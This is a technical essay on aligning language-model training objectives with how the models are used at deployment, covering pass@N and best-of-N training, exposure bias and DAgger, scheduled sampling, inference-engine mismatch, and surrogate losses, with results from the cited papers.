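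The method needs a cruder approximation when the model writes out its reasoning. Many different solutions can lead to the same answer, so the true $p$ is the sum of their probabilities, but the method uses the probability of a single solution. A solution of 100 tokens with an average probability of 0.9 per token has a total probability of about 0.00003. At values that low, the fine-tuning weight is almost exactly 1 for pass@N and $k$ for a vote, so it barely distinguishes easy problems from hard ones. This affects the majority-vote fine-tuning and the pass@N reinforcement learning described below, but not the pass@N fine-tuning, which used final answers without written reasoning.

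### Results on mathematics problems

For the pass@N experiment, Ousherovitch and Tewari fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on 5,000 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and tested it on 500 others. They gave every model two passes of ordinary training, then three passes with its own loss.

| Trained for | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt (ordinary) | 15.8 | 29.6 | 46.3 | 59.8 |
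| 4 attempts | 15.2 | 30.5 | 49.2 | 63.8 |
| 16 attempts | 14.5 | 30.1 | 50.9 | 66.2 |
| 64 attempts | 13.5 | 28.5 | 49.4 | 67.6 |

The figures are percentages of problems solved, with standard errors of about 1.5 to 2.2 points. Many of the differences between neighbouring rows are small enough to be noise, but the best model in each column is the one trained for that number of attempts, as the matching principle predicts.

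The majority-vote results are weaker. On the easier MATH problems, ordinary fine-tuning scored 23.3% with 8 votes, 23.6% with 16 and 23.9% with 64. Models trained for those numbers of votes scored 24.8%, 25.9% and 24.9%, but with standard errors near two points, none of these gains is clear. The model trained for 16 votes also scored highest at every number of votes, even 64, where the model trained for 64 should have done best. Ousherovitch and Tewari suggest that gradients become noisier as $N$ grows and that the vote threshold may have suited the 16-vote model better. With 64 votes, training with a 25% threshold made the model slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning, while a 40% threshold made it better.

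A direct way to train for $N$ attempts by reinforcement learning is to draw all $N$ responses during training and reward the group if any is correct. Each response can then get credit for the difference it makes to the group's reward. But if two responses in a group are correct, removing either one changes nothing, so neither gets any credit. Drawing 64 responses to every training prompt also takes a lot of compute. Ousherovitch and Tewari show that, if $p$ is known, their weight gives the same gradient on average with less variance. It can also be used to train for 64 attempts with as few as four responses per prompt.

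They applied it to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to a prompt and scores each against the group's average. With 32 attempts, standard GRPO solved 35.8% of problems, while a model trained for 16 attempts with the milder fine-tuning weight solved 40.0%, with no loss on single answers. The correct reinforcement learning weight gave only 37.2%, perhaps because its updates were too unstable. The 2.8-point difference between the two weights is not much larger than the standard error, but if it is real, training worked better with a less exact match to the deployment objective.

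The results for majority voting under reinforcement learning were odder, because the models trained for voting had a larger lead with a number of votes that neither had trained for. The model trained for 4 votes beat the standard one by only about half a point with 4 votes, and the model trained for 8 votes did so by about the same amount with 8. With 16 votes, they scored 23.0% and 20.9% respectively, against the standard model's 19.2%. These models may have learned something useful for voting in general, but the results give little reason to think that the gains came from matching the exact number of votes.

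### The cost in single-answer accuracy

A loss in pass@1 matters even to a developer who plans to sample many times. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, point out that a deployed system may not have the time or money for several attempts, may have no reliable way to check answers to some prompts, and often needs a good single answer to fall back on.

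It is not obvious why pass@1 should fall at all. The pass@N weight is never negative, so on any one prompt the gradient points in the same direction as in ordinary training. Neglecting easy prompts should slow their improvement, not reverse it. The explanation offered by Barakat and colleagues is that prompts share the model's parameters, so an update that helps with one can hurt another. Let $a(x)$ be the inner product of the gradient of $p(x)$ with the average gradient over all prompts. It is positive if learning prompt $x$ also tends to raise pass@1 overall, and negative if it tends to lower it. A small step that improves pass@N will reduce pass@1 when

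$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[N(1-p(x))^{N-1}\,a(x)\big]<0$$

Without the weights, this average could never be negative, but it can be if the weights concentrate on hard prompts and those prompts interfere with the rest.

Barakat and colleagues found this pattern in an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, on a selection of 86 hard and 464 easy mathematics problems. The hard problems tended to have negative values of $a(x)$ and the easy ones positive values. The average was positive when all problems were weighted equally but negative under the pass@N weights.

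A smaller mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, was then trained in five separate runs to succeed at least once in eight attempts. Pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, while pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The gradients for pass@1 and pass@8 were slightly aligned at the start, with a cosine of 0.03, but grew increasingly opposed, reaching −0.25 by the end. The model lost more with one attempt than it gained with eight, so this training is a poor choice unless the developer is sure of always using eight.

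Reinforcement learning does not always require this trade-off, because a model that finds more correct answers while exploring has more to learn from. In experiments by Ousherovitch and Tewari, GRPO with the weight for 4 attempts raised pass@1 from 8.3% to 8.8%. They also fine-tuned one model in the ordinary way and another for 16 attempts, then gave both the same standard GRPO training. The second model had the higher pass@1 afterward, 5.6% against 4.1%, but this test used only 100 questions.

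Standard reinforcement learning has the opposite problem. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, used GRPO to train a model to write proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. Training improved results for up to 16 attempts, but with several hundred attempts the model did worse than before training. When the number of attempts $N$ is that large, the proofs that matter are those with a probability near $1/N$. For example, if a correct proof has a probability of 1/512, raising that probability by a fifth increases the chance of success in 512 attempts from 63% to 70%. GRPO mostly reinforced correct proofs that were already likely and hardly ever made the rarest ones more likely.

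He et al. reduced the reward for a correct proof by up to a quarter, with the largest reduction for the most probable proofs. This improved success over many attempts but slightly lowered it with one or two. Combined with a stronger KL penalty and a second round of updates on each batch, the method found proofs for 8,065 of the 9,600 training problems, compared with 7,860 for standard GRPO and 7,707 for the untrained model. The reward does not contain the number of attempts, $N$, or any formula for the decoding procedure. So a developer who plans to sample many times has good reason to change the training objective, but may not need to copy the decoding procedure into it.

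### Best-of-N with a learned reward

Open-ended tasks have no checker, so best-of-N relies on a reward model to choose a response. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal in this case as the inference-time win rate, which is how often the trained model's response is better than the reference model's when both use the same decoding procedure. The paper proves that, for any decoding procedure, standard RLHF finds the best policy if the reward is transformed in the right way. In general, though, the right transformation depends on the policy it is supposed to produce, so it is impractical to compute for a real model.

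For best-of-N, they have a workable recipe:

1. Calibrate the reward. For each training prompt, draw 100 responses from the reference model and replace the raw score of any new response with the share of those 100 that it beats. A calibrated reward of $u=0.9$ means that the response is better than 90% of what the reference model writes for that prompt.
2. Transform the calibrated reward to suit the procedure. For best-of-4, $e^{10u}$ works well.
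3. Run standard RLHF with the transformed reward.

Without the transformation, moving from $u=0.5$ to $u=0.9$ raises the reward four times as much as moving from 0.9 to 1. With $e^{10u}$, the second move raises it about 1.75 times as much as the first. This suits best-of-4 because the system keeps only the best response, so occasional excellent responses are more useful than consistently decent ones. Searching for a good transformation also takes little compute, because calibration spreads the reference model's rewards evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt. Balashankar and colleagues could therefore calculate how a transformation would perform without training a model.

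The same recipe can protect against an attacker who keeps sampling until the model produces something harmful. The output that matters is then the worst of $N$ samples, and $-e^{-10u}$ puts nearly all the weight on avoiding the lowest values of $u$.

In experiments with PaLM-2 S, a Google model, the method's win rate was up to 3% higher than the best competing method's for helpfulness and up to 8% higher for summarisation, both with best-of-4. For harmlessness, judged by the worst of several responses, it was up to 5% higher. The winning responses were chosen by a larger reward model that agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time. Matching the procedure may not account for all of the gain, since calibration without any special transformation also improved the ordinary single-response win rate for helpfulness and harmlessness. The method also makes RLHF more complex, in part because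 it needs the 100 reference responses for each prompt.

Best-of-N distillation uses the same selection for a different purpose. It trains a policy so that one response looks like the best of $N$ from the reference model, and the deployed system then has to generate only one. In terms of the calibrated reward, best-of-N sampling gives a response the probability

$$N\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,u^{N-1}$$

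RLHF with a reward of $\log u$ and $\beta=1/(N-1)$ has exactly this distribution as its solution, because $\exp\big((N-1)\log u\big)=u^{N-1}$. Distillation therefore moves the selection from deployment into training. For a model that will answer once, it gives close to the highest possible win rate at a given KL divergence, but it is not the best preparation for another round of best-of-N. The logarithm is steep near zero and fairly flat near one, so training mostly teaches the model to avoid bad responses, which best-of-4 would discard anyway. Balashankar and colleagues confirmed by calculation that $\log u$ gives a lower best-of-4 win rate than $e^{10u}$ at the same divergence.

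Ousherovitch and Tewari also tried training for best-of-N with a language model that generates protein sequences. In one task, the model had to produce a sequence whose water-repelling properties balanced those of a given protein, for a maximum reward of 10. The model with standard training averaged 7.3 with one sample and 8.3 with the best of eight. The model trained for best-of-4 averaged 5.8 with one sample, but 9.6 with the best of eight.

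### When the procedure is unknown or may change

A developer who releases a model to the public can't know how everyone will use it. Some users will take the first response, while others will draw dozens and run a checker on them. Even a company that controls its own deployment may change the decoding procedure after training.

A wrong guess about the number of samples seems to do limited harm. In the MATH experiment, training for only 4 attempts still gained 4 points over ordinary training when the model got 64 attempts. Training for 64 lowered the score by about 1 point when the model got 4. Balashankar and colleagues tested $e^{5u}$, which suits best-of-2, and $e^{10u}$ with 2, 4 and 32 samples. Both beat the competing methods every time. Ousherovitch and Tewari also estimate how well training for one budget will transfer to another by measuring how much the two weights overlap as $p$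 varies. They correctly predicted that the model trained for 16 attempts would overtake the one trained for 4 at a budget of 8, where it scored 40.3% to the other's 39.9%. They also predicted that the 64-attempt model would overtake the 16-attempt model at a budget of 32, but it was still half a point behind.

Differences in what users want are harder to handle. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, train one model for several procedures and rewards at once. Their objective combines the average rewards after each procedure, for example by taking a weighted sum or the lowest average. To optimise it, they estimate how much making each sampled response more likely would improve the combined result, and use that estimate as the reward in GRPO.

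In one example, responses are numbers between 0 and 1. One user's reward is $1-y^2$, which is highest at 0, and the other's is $1-(1-y)^2$, which is highest at 1. Training on the average of the two rewards produces a model that always answers 0.5, which gives each user a reward of 0.75. If each user can choose the better of two samples, the best model spreads its responses evenly between 0 and 1, and each user gets 0.83 on average. A user who takes only one sample from this model gets 0.67 on average, which is less than the 0.75 from always answering 0.5.

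The same thing happened with real rewards. Takakura and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for helpfulness and harmlessness, assuming that one reward or the other would be used to select the best of four responses. The model achieved better combinations of the two rewards than a model trained on their weighted average when they used this selection, but had no advantage when they took single responses.

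This only partly answers the objection. The developer doesn't have to know which reward a particular user will apply, and users can even choose the response they like best. But the developer still has to list the likely rewards and procedures in advance and decide how much each one counts. The experiment also varied only the reward, with best-of-4 in both cases, so it did not test a model that must serve some users who vote, others who run a checker and others who take the first answer. The framework allows single-response use as one of the procedures, which would put pass@1 into the objective alongside pass@N. Barakat and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a similar combination as a remedy for falling pass@1.

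## The case for training on the model's own outputs

A deployed model continues its own text with any decoding procedure, while in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning it only continues text that people wrote. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, because training never exposes the model to its own mistakes. If a model writes 7 × 8 = 54 during a calculation, it has to continue from that error, but few of the demonstrations it learned from contain such errors, and even fewer show how to recover from them.

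Under the matching principle, the model should train on prefixes it wrote itself. Reinforcement learning already does this, as does online preference learning, in which the model writes the responses that raters compare. The case for doing it more widely rests on a theoretical argument that small errors compound and on measurements of how language models behave when they continue their own text.

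### Why errors can grow with the square of the length

The theory comes from imitation learning, where a learner copies an expert's decisions, such as how to steer a car. The simplest method trains on a record of the expert at work, as supervised fine-tuning does. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that errors can then compound. Let $T$ be the horizon, the number of decisions in the task, and let each decision cost between 0 and 1. If the learner $\pi$ disagrees with the expert $\pi^*$ with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations that the expert gets into, its expected total cost $C$ satisfies

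$$C(\pi)\le C(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon$$

The $T^2$ term arises because the learner can make its first mistake at any of $T$ steps, and that mistake can cause errors in up to $T$ steps by taking the learner into situations that its training data do not cover.

With an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps, $T^2\epsilon$ is 100, so the bound allows every step to be wrong. A learner that never recovers from its first mistake would get about 37 steps wrong on average. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence prediction example in which the average is about 29. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the average would be 1. The quadratic growth is clearest at low error rates. At 0.001, the learner that never recovers makes about 5 mistakes over 100 steps and 19 over 200.

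Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which collects the expert's decisions in situations that the learner gets into:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the situations it reaches.
3. Have the expert label each of them with the right decision.
4. Add these labels to the data, train a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeat from step 2.

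At the end, the developer keeps whichever policy did best in validation. Now let $\epsilon'$ be the rate of disagreement in the learner's own situations. The bound becomes

$$C(\pi)\le C(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon'$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong decision can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a mistake costs one step and the expert can repair it at once, $u$ is 1, and an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps adds at most 1 to the expected cost. If the repair takes five costly steps, it adds at most 5. DAgger's guarantee has this form plus a constant.

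The improvement requires an expert that can label any situation the learner reaches. It also requires that mistakes be recoverable. If they aren't, as when a car drives off a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again. The two error rates also can't be compared directly, because a learner with an error rate of 0.01 in the expert's situations may do worse across the more varied situations it reaches by itself. DAgger can only do as well as the best available policy across all of those situations. The proof also needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$ and a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have. Even so, DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros.

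An expert is hard to provide for a language model, because someone would have to supply the right next token after every flawed prefix, and for an essay that has gone wrong in its second paragraph there may be no clear answer. In some tasks, the correct labels are already known. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) applies DAgger to a system that finds a chain of passages to answer a question. A wrong passage stays in the search query for all later steps, but the developer knows the full set of correct passages and can always tell which ones the system still needs.

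### When ordinary imitation is enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the quadratic bound is too pessimistic for learners trained with the log loss, which is the loss language models use. The next-token losses of a response add up to $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, so next-token training is already fitting a distribution over whole responses. If the model is well-specified, meaning that its family contains the true distribution, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the trained model satisfies

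$$D_H^2(\hat\pi,\pi^*)\le\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate models, $n$ is the number of training sequences, and $D_H$ is the Hellinger distance, which measures how much two distributions over complete sequences differ. The horizon does not appear in the formula. Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the candidate models, access to an interactive expert has no advantage over this kind of training. When they trained imitators of a simulated walking robot and an Atari player, the gap between imitator and expert did not widen as the task got longer. Their results for language generation were broadly similar but less clear-cut.

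A real model family probably doesn't contain the true distribution of human text. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that when it doesn't, the error again depends on length. Next-token training can then select a model whose squared distance from the true distribution is larger than that of the best model in the family by a factor proportional to the number of tokens. If the best model's squared distance is 0.0001, the trained model's could be on the order of 0.1 at 1,000 tokens.

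This supports the worry about exposure bias, but not necessarily the remedy. The same factor affects any objective that sums a separate loss for each token, including those used in online imitation learning. So a developer could label the model's own text, as in DAgger, and still face error that grows with length. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the data contain enough information to avoid this growth. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, however, no efficient algorithm can bring the factor close to a constant, even for a simple class of models.

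### How language models drift

*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compares models' uncertainty about human text with their uncertainty about text they generated. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text, meaning it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 24 equally likely words. On its own text, its perplexity rose to 61.2. A perfect model would have the same perplexity on both. For another model of the same general type, trained on different text, perplexity rose much less, from 28.1 to 34.7.

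Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) repeated the comparison with newer and larger models in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*. They tested four families, with up to 72 billion parameters, on encyclopedia articles, stories and code. Human text was as predictable late in a passage as early on, or slightly more so, but when the models continued their own text, their predictions grew steadily less certain. For prose, the fitted exponent relating this calibration error to model size was around −0.05, so a model ten times larger would have an error only about 11% smaller. For code the exponent was around −0.3, which would halve the error.

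One explanation is that human text contains a long tail of rare words and ideas. A model must give some probability to those that appeared only once in training, and when it generates one, it has to continue from a prefix for which it has little training data. More data helps slowly because it also adds new rare words and ideas. Code has a shorter tail, which may be why size helps more there.

These measurements concern models sampled without correction, and deployed assistants do write long, coherent answers. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning and a lower sampling temperature both reduce the excess uncertainty but raise the loss on human text. In the largest tuned models, uncertainty fell below the calibrated level. A developer can therefore suppress the drift without removing its cause, but the model then produces less varied text, a drawback for anyone who wants to draw 64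 answers and pick the best. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) links accumulated errors to poor generation quality and explains why perplexity on human text fails to reveal those errors.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether a model's own mistakes cause further mistakes, which rising uncertainty doesn't prove. They gave models a list of words, each with a number. In every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. They then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and checked whether it still added correctly at turn 100. An answer counted as correct if the model had added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

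Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after 100 turns of correct history, but they too got worse when the history contained errors. The exception was a group of Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, whose accuracy held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong.

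This result may not be good evidence for training on the model's own outputs, because Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations for it. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce successful answers instead of likely continuations. Or the history may simply not have affected the models' answers, since their earlier reasoning was removed from the context and they did not refer back to earlier answers. Deleting the history also reduced the problem in ordinary models, with no extra training.

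### Matching the features of real text

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but most text has no unit test or answer key to provide one. In *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) propose Energy-Based Fine-Tuning (EBFT), which trains on the model's own samples using only ordinary text. In a shorter article, *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (2026), they accept that, in theory, a perfectly optimised next-token loss would recover the true distribution and remove the compounding problem, but they say that no real model achieves this.

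EBFT matches average features of the model's completions to those of real completions. Write $c$ for a context, $\hat y$ for a completion from the model, $y$ for a real one, and $\phi$ for a function that turns a context and completion into a list of numbers. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FM}}=\mathbb{E}_c\Big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid c)}[\phi(c,\hat y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid c)}[\phi(c,y)]\,\Big\|^2$$

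where $p$ is the distribution of real text. If the features are rich enough, only the true distribution brings this to zero. Jelassi and colleagues take $\phi$ from a frozen copy of the model, using its internal activations a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through its layers.

For each context, the model samples several completions of just eight tokens. Let $f_j$ be the features of the $j$-th sample, $f^{*}$ those of the real completion, and $m_j$ the average features of the model's other samples. In its basic form, the reward for the $j$-th sample is

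$$r_j=2\,f_j\cdot f^{*}-2\,f_j\cdot m_j$$

The first part of the reward favours similarity to the real completion. The second penalises similarity to the model's other samples, which keeps the model from producing the same typical answer every time. A standard reinforcement learning update then makes high-reward completions more likely. The experiments also rescaled the features so that a few would not dominate, and some runs added a small amount of ordinary next-token loss.

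The main comparison used Qwen2.5-1.5B and 100,000 programming questions with reference solutions. The rival methods were supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with a reward for passing unit tests.

| Method | Greedy accuracy | pass@16 | Loss on held-out solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 48.4% | 71.5% | 0.338 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.3% | 72.8% | 0.289 |
| Reinforcement learning with unit tests | 53.5% | 75.2% | 0.774 |
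| EBFT | 54.8% | 77.1% | 0.207 |

The figures here are each method's best results. EBFT did at least as well as reinforcement learning without seeing a unit test, except on single sampled answers when starting from a supervised checkpoint, where reinforcement learning led 52.9% to 51.0%. On raw Python code, where there were no answers to check, EBFT solved 52.4% of problems with one sampled answer and supervised fine-tuning solved 46.7%. EBFT also transferred better to other programming languages, raising greedy accuracy from 50.6% to 52.4%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 46.5%.

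EBFT's better held-out loss, shown in the last column of the table, complicates the explanation. This loss measures prediction after human-written prefixes, which is what supervised fine-tuning trains for. Removing exposure bias should help a model continue its own text, but there is no obvious reason for it to help the model continue human-written text. Jelassi and colleagues suggest that their rescaled loss approximates a next-token loss over whole sequences when the model is already close to the data. If so, part of the gain comes from a better way of fitting the data rather than from the change of prefixes. The model also never continues more than seven of its own tokens during training, although its advantage in matching features grew for longer completions.

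Each EBFT update is slower than an ordinary one because the model has to generate text, so Jelassi and colleagues recommend it as a later stage of training. They have tested it on models with up to 7 billion parameters.

### Why feeding the model its own tokens can fail

A method that takes less compute keeps the supervised data and sometimes replaces a token in the prefix with one the model has generated. Bengio and colleagues proposed it in 2015 and called it scheduled sampling. Training begins with real prefixes and gradually replaces more of their tokens, until the model sees only its own. The method contributed to a winning entry in an image-captioning competition that year. But Huszár (2015) proved in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* that the scheduled sampling objective has the wrong optimum, so the method would not recover the true distribution even with unlimited data and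 a perfect model family.

Suppose the training data contain only two texts, "New York" and "Los Angeles", equally often. In one training step, the text is "New York", but the model generates the first token itself and produces "Los". The target for the second token is still "York", as in the original text, so the model learns that "York" can follow "Los". If the model always generates its own first token, that token carries no information about the target, and the best prediction gives "York" and "Angeles" equal probability. A fully trained model would write "New Angeles" or "Los York" in half of its outputs.

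In general, let $P$ be the true distribution, $Q$ the model's, and $\lambda$ the probability of keeping the real first token. For two tokens, scheduled sampling minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_1\|Q_1)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_1}\mathrm{KL}(P_{2\mid z}\|Q_{2\mid z})+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q_1}\mathrm{KL}(P_2\|Q_{2\mid z})$$

The subscripts 1 and 2 refer to the two tokens, and $2\mid z$ means the second token given that the first is $z$. The last term pulls the model's prediction towards $P_2$, the overall frequency of second tokens regardless of the first. With $\lambda=1$ this is ordinary training, and the optimum is correct. With $\lambda=0.5$, a quarter of the outputs in the example would be mixed-up names. The schedule moves $\lambda$ from 1 towards 0, so the objective is worst at the end of training.

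DAgger avoids this because its expert responds to the situation the learner actually reached. After "Los", an expert would supply "Angeles". *Professor Forcing* (2016) describes scheduled sampling as closely related to DAgger, but scheduled sampling changes the prefix while keeping the label for the original prefix. Huszár suspects that scheduled sampling encourages a model to ignore the prefix and learn which tokens are common at each position. Such a model may well recover from mistakes more easily, because earlier tokens have little effect on its predictions. To explain the captioning result, Huszár guesses that training stopped before reaching the bad optimum.

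Huszár accepted the matching principle, that a training objective should reflect how people will use the model, but he traced the problem to the loss instead of the prefixes. Ordinary training minimises $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$, which heavily penalises a model for giving low probability to real text but penalises it less for generating implausible text. He argued that $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ better suits the goal of producing text that looks real to a reader. It can't be computed directly, because the probability of a generated text under $P$ is unknown, so he suggested approximating it with adversarial training, in which a second network learns to tell real samples from generated ones.

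### When training and deployment run on different engines

Large reinforcement learning systems can have a mismatch between generation and training, even though reinforcement learning ought to be free of exposure bias. They use one program, the inference engine, to generate responses quickly and another, the training engine, to compute gradients precisely. The two hold the same parameters but can differ in numerical precision and other details, so they give slightly different probabilities to the same text. These differences can compound over many tokens. If one engine makes each token 1% more likely than the other does, it makes a 500-token response about 145 times as likely.

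Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* that this changes what training should aim for. Write $\pi_k$ for the policy in the training engine after $k$ updates, $\mu_k$ for the policy that the inference engine produces from the same parameters, and $J$ for expected reward. Users interact with $\mu$, but standard methods improve $\pi$. Let $g_k=J(\mu_k)-J(\pi_k)$ be the gap between the two engines, which is negative when the deployed policy does worse. The improvement that users see then splits into three terms:

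$$J(\mu_{k+1})-J(\mu_k)=g_{k+1}+\big[J(\pi_{k+1})-J(\pi_k)\big]-g_k$$

These are the gap after the update, the improvement in the training engine, and the gap before the update with its sign reversed.

Suppose the deployed policy solves 60% of problems and its counterpart in the training engine solves 61%. An update raises the training policy to 63%, but the deployed policy solves only 59% once the inference engine loads the new parameters. The three terms are −4, +2 and +1 points, so the deployed policy has lost a point even though training appears to be going well.

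Liang and colleagues call their goal Monotonic Inference Policy Improvement (MIPI), meaning that every update should improve $\mu$. Their method, Monotonic Inference Policy Update (MIPU), pursues it in two steps:

1. Propose an update. The last two terms add up to $J(\pi_{k+1})-J(\mu_k)$, so the training engine tries to improve on the policy that generated the samples. It runs GRPO but multiplies each token's contribution by $\pi_k/\mu_k$, the ratio of the two engines' probabilities, capped at 2 so that a few extreme tokens cannot dominate. GRPO's usual limit on the size of an update applies separately.
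2. Accept or reject it. The inference engine loads the new parameters and answers a set of validation problems. The method then estimates the gap after the update by checking whether the training engine favours the better answers more strongly than the inference engine does. If it does, by more than a set tolerance, the system goes back to the previous checkpoint.

The experiments deliberately made the mismatch large by running the inference engine with 8-bit numbers. The scores are average accuracies over five mathematics benchmarks.

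| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 64.4 | 50.9 |
| Ignoring tokens with a large mismatch | 63.4 | 51.7 |
| Reducing the learning rate over time | 65.7 | 52.2 |
| MIPU | 66.7 | 54.0 |

MIPU was also the only method whose performance did not collapse or fall sharply as training continued. Both its corrected update and its acceptance test contributed. On Qwen3-4B, the corrected update alone scored 65.4, and the acceptance test alone scored 62.8, below standard GRPO. The test alone prevented collapse, but it had few good updates to accept. The choice of which updates to reject mattered, because a version that rejected updates at random collapsed despite rejecting 67% of them, compared with 53.5% for the acceptance test. A stricter test also did harm, and in one run it rejected almost every update after about 280 steps.

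Despite its name, MIPU does not guarantee monotonic improvement, because the estimate in its second step is only a rough warning sign. Reducing the learning rate, which involves no measurement of the deployed policy, achieved about half of MIPU's gain in peak accuracy on both models. Liang and colleagues also did not compare MIPU with methods that make the engines agree more closely, such as a change of number format that other researchers had proposed. Where such a method is practical, a developer could remove much of the mismatch without changing the training objective.

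## The case for a training objective that differs: surrogate losses and later decisions

Users see only the trained model, so one can judge a training objective solely by the model it produces. The KL penalty in RLHF, for example, is purely a training tool, since no user cares how far a policy has moved from its reference model. A developer may want a surrogate objective because the real goal is too hard to optimise, or because nobody yet knows exactly how people will use the model.

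### Counting errors with a different loss

The theory is most complete for classification. A spam filter computes a score $f(x)$ for each email $x$ and marks it as spam if the score is positive. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ for spam and $-1$ for other mail. The margin $\alpha=y\,f(x)$ is positive when the filter is right, and the goal is to have as few negative margins as possible.

Training on the number of errors rarely works. A small change to the filter's parameters usually leaves every email's score on the same side of zero, so the count stays the same and the gradient is zero. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, note that minimising the count is computationally intractable for many families of classifiers. Developers instead minimise a smoother function, such as the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-\alpha})$.

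| Margin | Errors | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 2.13 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.13 |

Raising an email's margin from −2 to −1 leaves the email misclassified but lowers the logistic loss, so gradient descent has a direction to follow.

Minimising the logistic loss also minimises errors if the model family is flexible enough. Let $\eta$ be the probability that a particular email is spam. The best filter gives it a positive score when $\eta$ is above 1/2 and a negative score when $\eta$ is below 1/2. For a surrogate loss $\phi$, the expected loss of a score $s$ is

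$$\eta\,\phi(s)+(1-\eta)\,\phi(-s)$$

The surrogate is classification-calibrated if, for every $\eta$ other than 1/2, a score with the wrong sign has a strictly higher expected loss than the best score. The logistic loss is calibrated because its best score, $\log\big(\eta/(1-\eta)\big)$, has the right sign. For example, it is 0.85 for $\eta=0.7$ and −0.85 for $\eta=0.3$.

Bartlett and colleagues proved that calibration is exactly what a surrogate needs. Let $R(f)$ be the error rate of a classifier and $R^*$ the lowest possible error rate, and let $R_\phi(f)$ and $R_\phi^*$ be the same quantities for the surrogate loss. Then

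$$\psi\big(R(f)-R^*\big)\le R_\phi(f)-R_\phi^*$$

where $\psi$ is a function that depends on the surrogate. If the surrogate is calibrated, driving the right-hand side to zero also drives the excess error to zero. For the logistic loss, $\psi(t)$ is at least $t^2/2$. A filter whose logistic loss is within 0.005 of the minimum therefore has an error rate at most 10 percentage points above the best possible. Within 0.00005, the limit is 1 point.

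This guarantee is relative to the best of all possible functions, and a real model family may not contain any function that performs nearly as well. Suppose a classifier can only multiply its input by one number, so that $f(x)=\theta x$. In the data, 60% of examples have $x=1$ and label $+1$, and the other 40% have $x=10$ and label $-1$. Any positive $\theta$ misclassifies 40% of examples, and any negative $\theta$ misclassifies 60%. Minimizing the logistic loss still gives a negative $\theta$, because scores in the smaller group are ten times as large, so mistakes there add much more to the loss. A developer who minimized the number of errors directly would get a positive $\theta$ and therefore a more accurate classifier.

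There is a statistical reason to use a surrogate as well as a computational one. Bartlett and colleagues point out that some model families are so rich that a low error count on the training data guarantees nothing about new data. For some of these families, a low surrogate loss still gives a guarantee.

### Dropout and the diffusion loss

Running the network differently in training than in deployment can also help. Dropout, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced in 2012, switches off a random half of a network's hidden units at each training step. At deployment all the units are on, with their outgoing weights halved so that the next layer receives about the same total input. On a test of 10,000 handwritten digits, dropout reduced the errors of a standard network from 160 to about 130. Dropping a fifth of the input pixels as well reduced them to about 110.

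Dropout switches off random units during training, which stops each unit from relying on a few particular others. At deployment every unit is on, and the full network roughly averages the predictions of the many smaller networks that were trained. A developer could remove this mismatch by switching off units at deployment too, but each prediction would be noisier. Leaving every unit on during training would also remove it, but would bring back the overfitting that dropout reduces. Dropout is less useful when data are plentiful, and developers of large language models often leave it out of pretraining.

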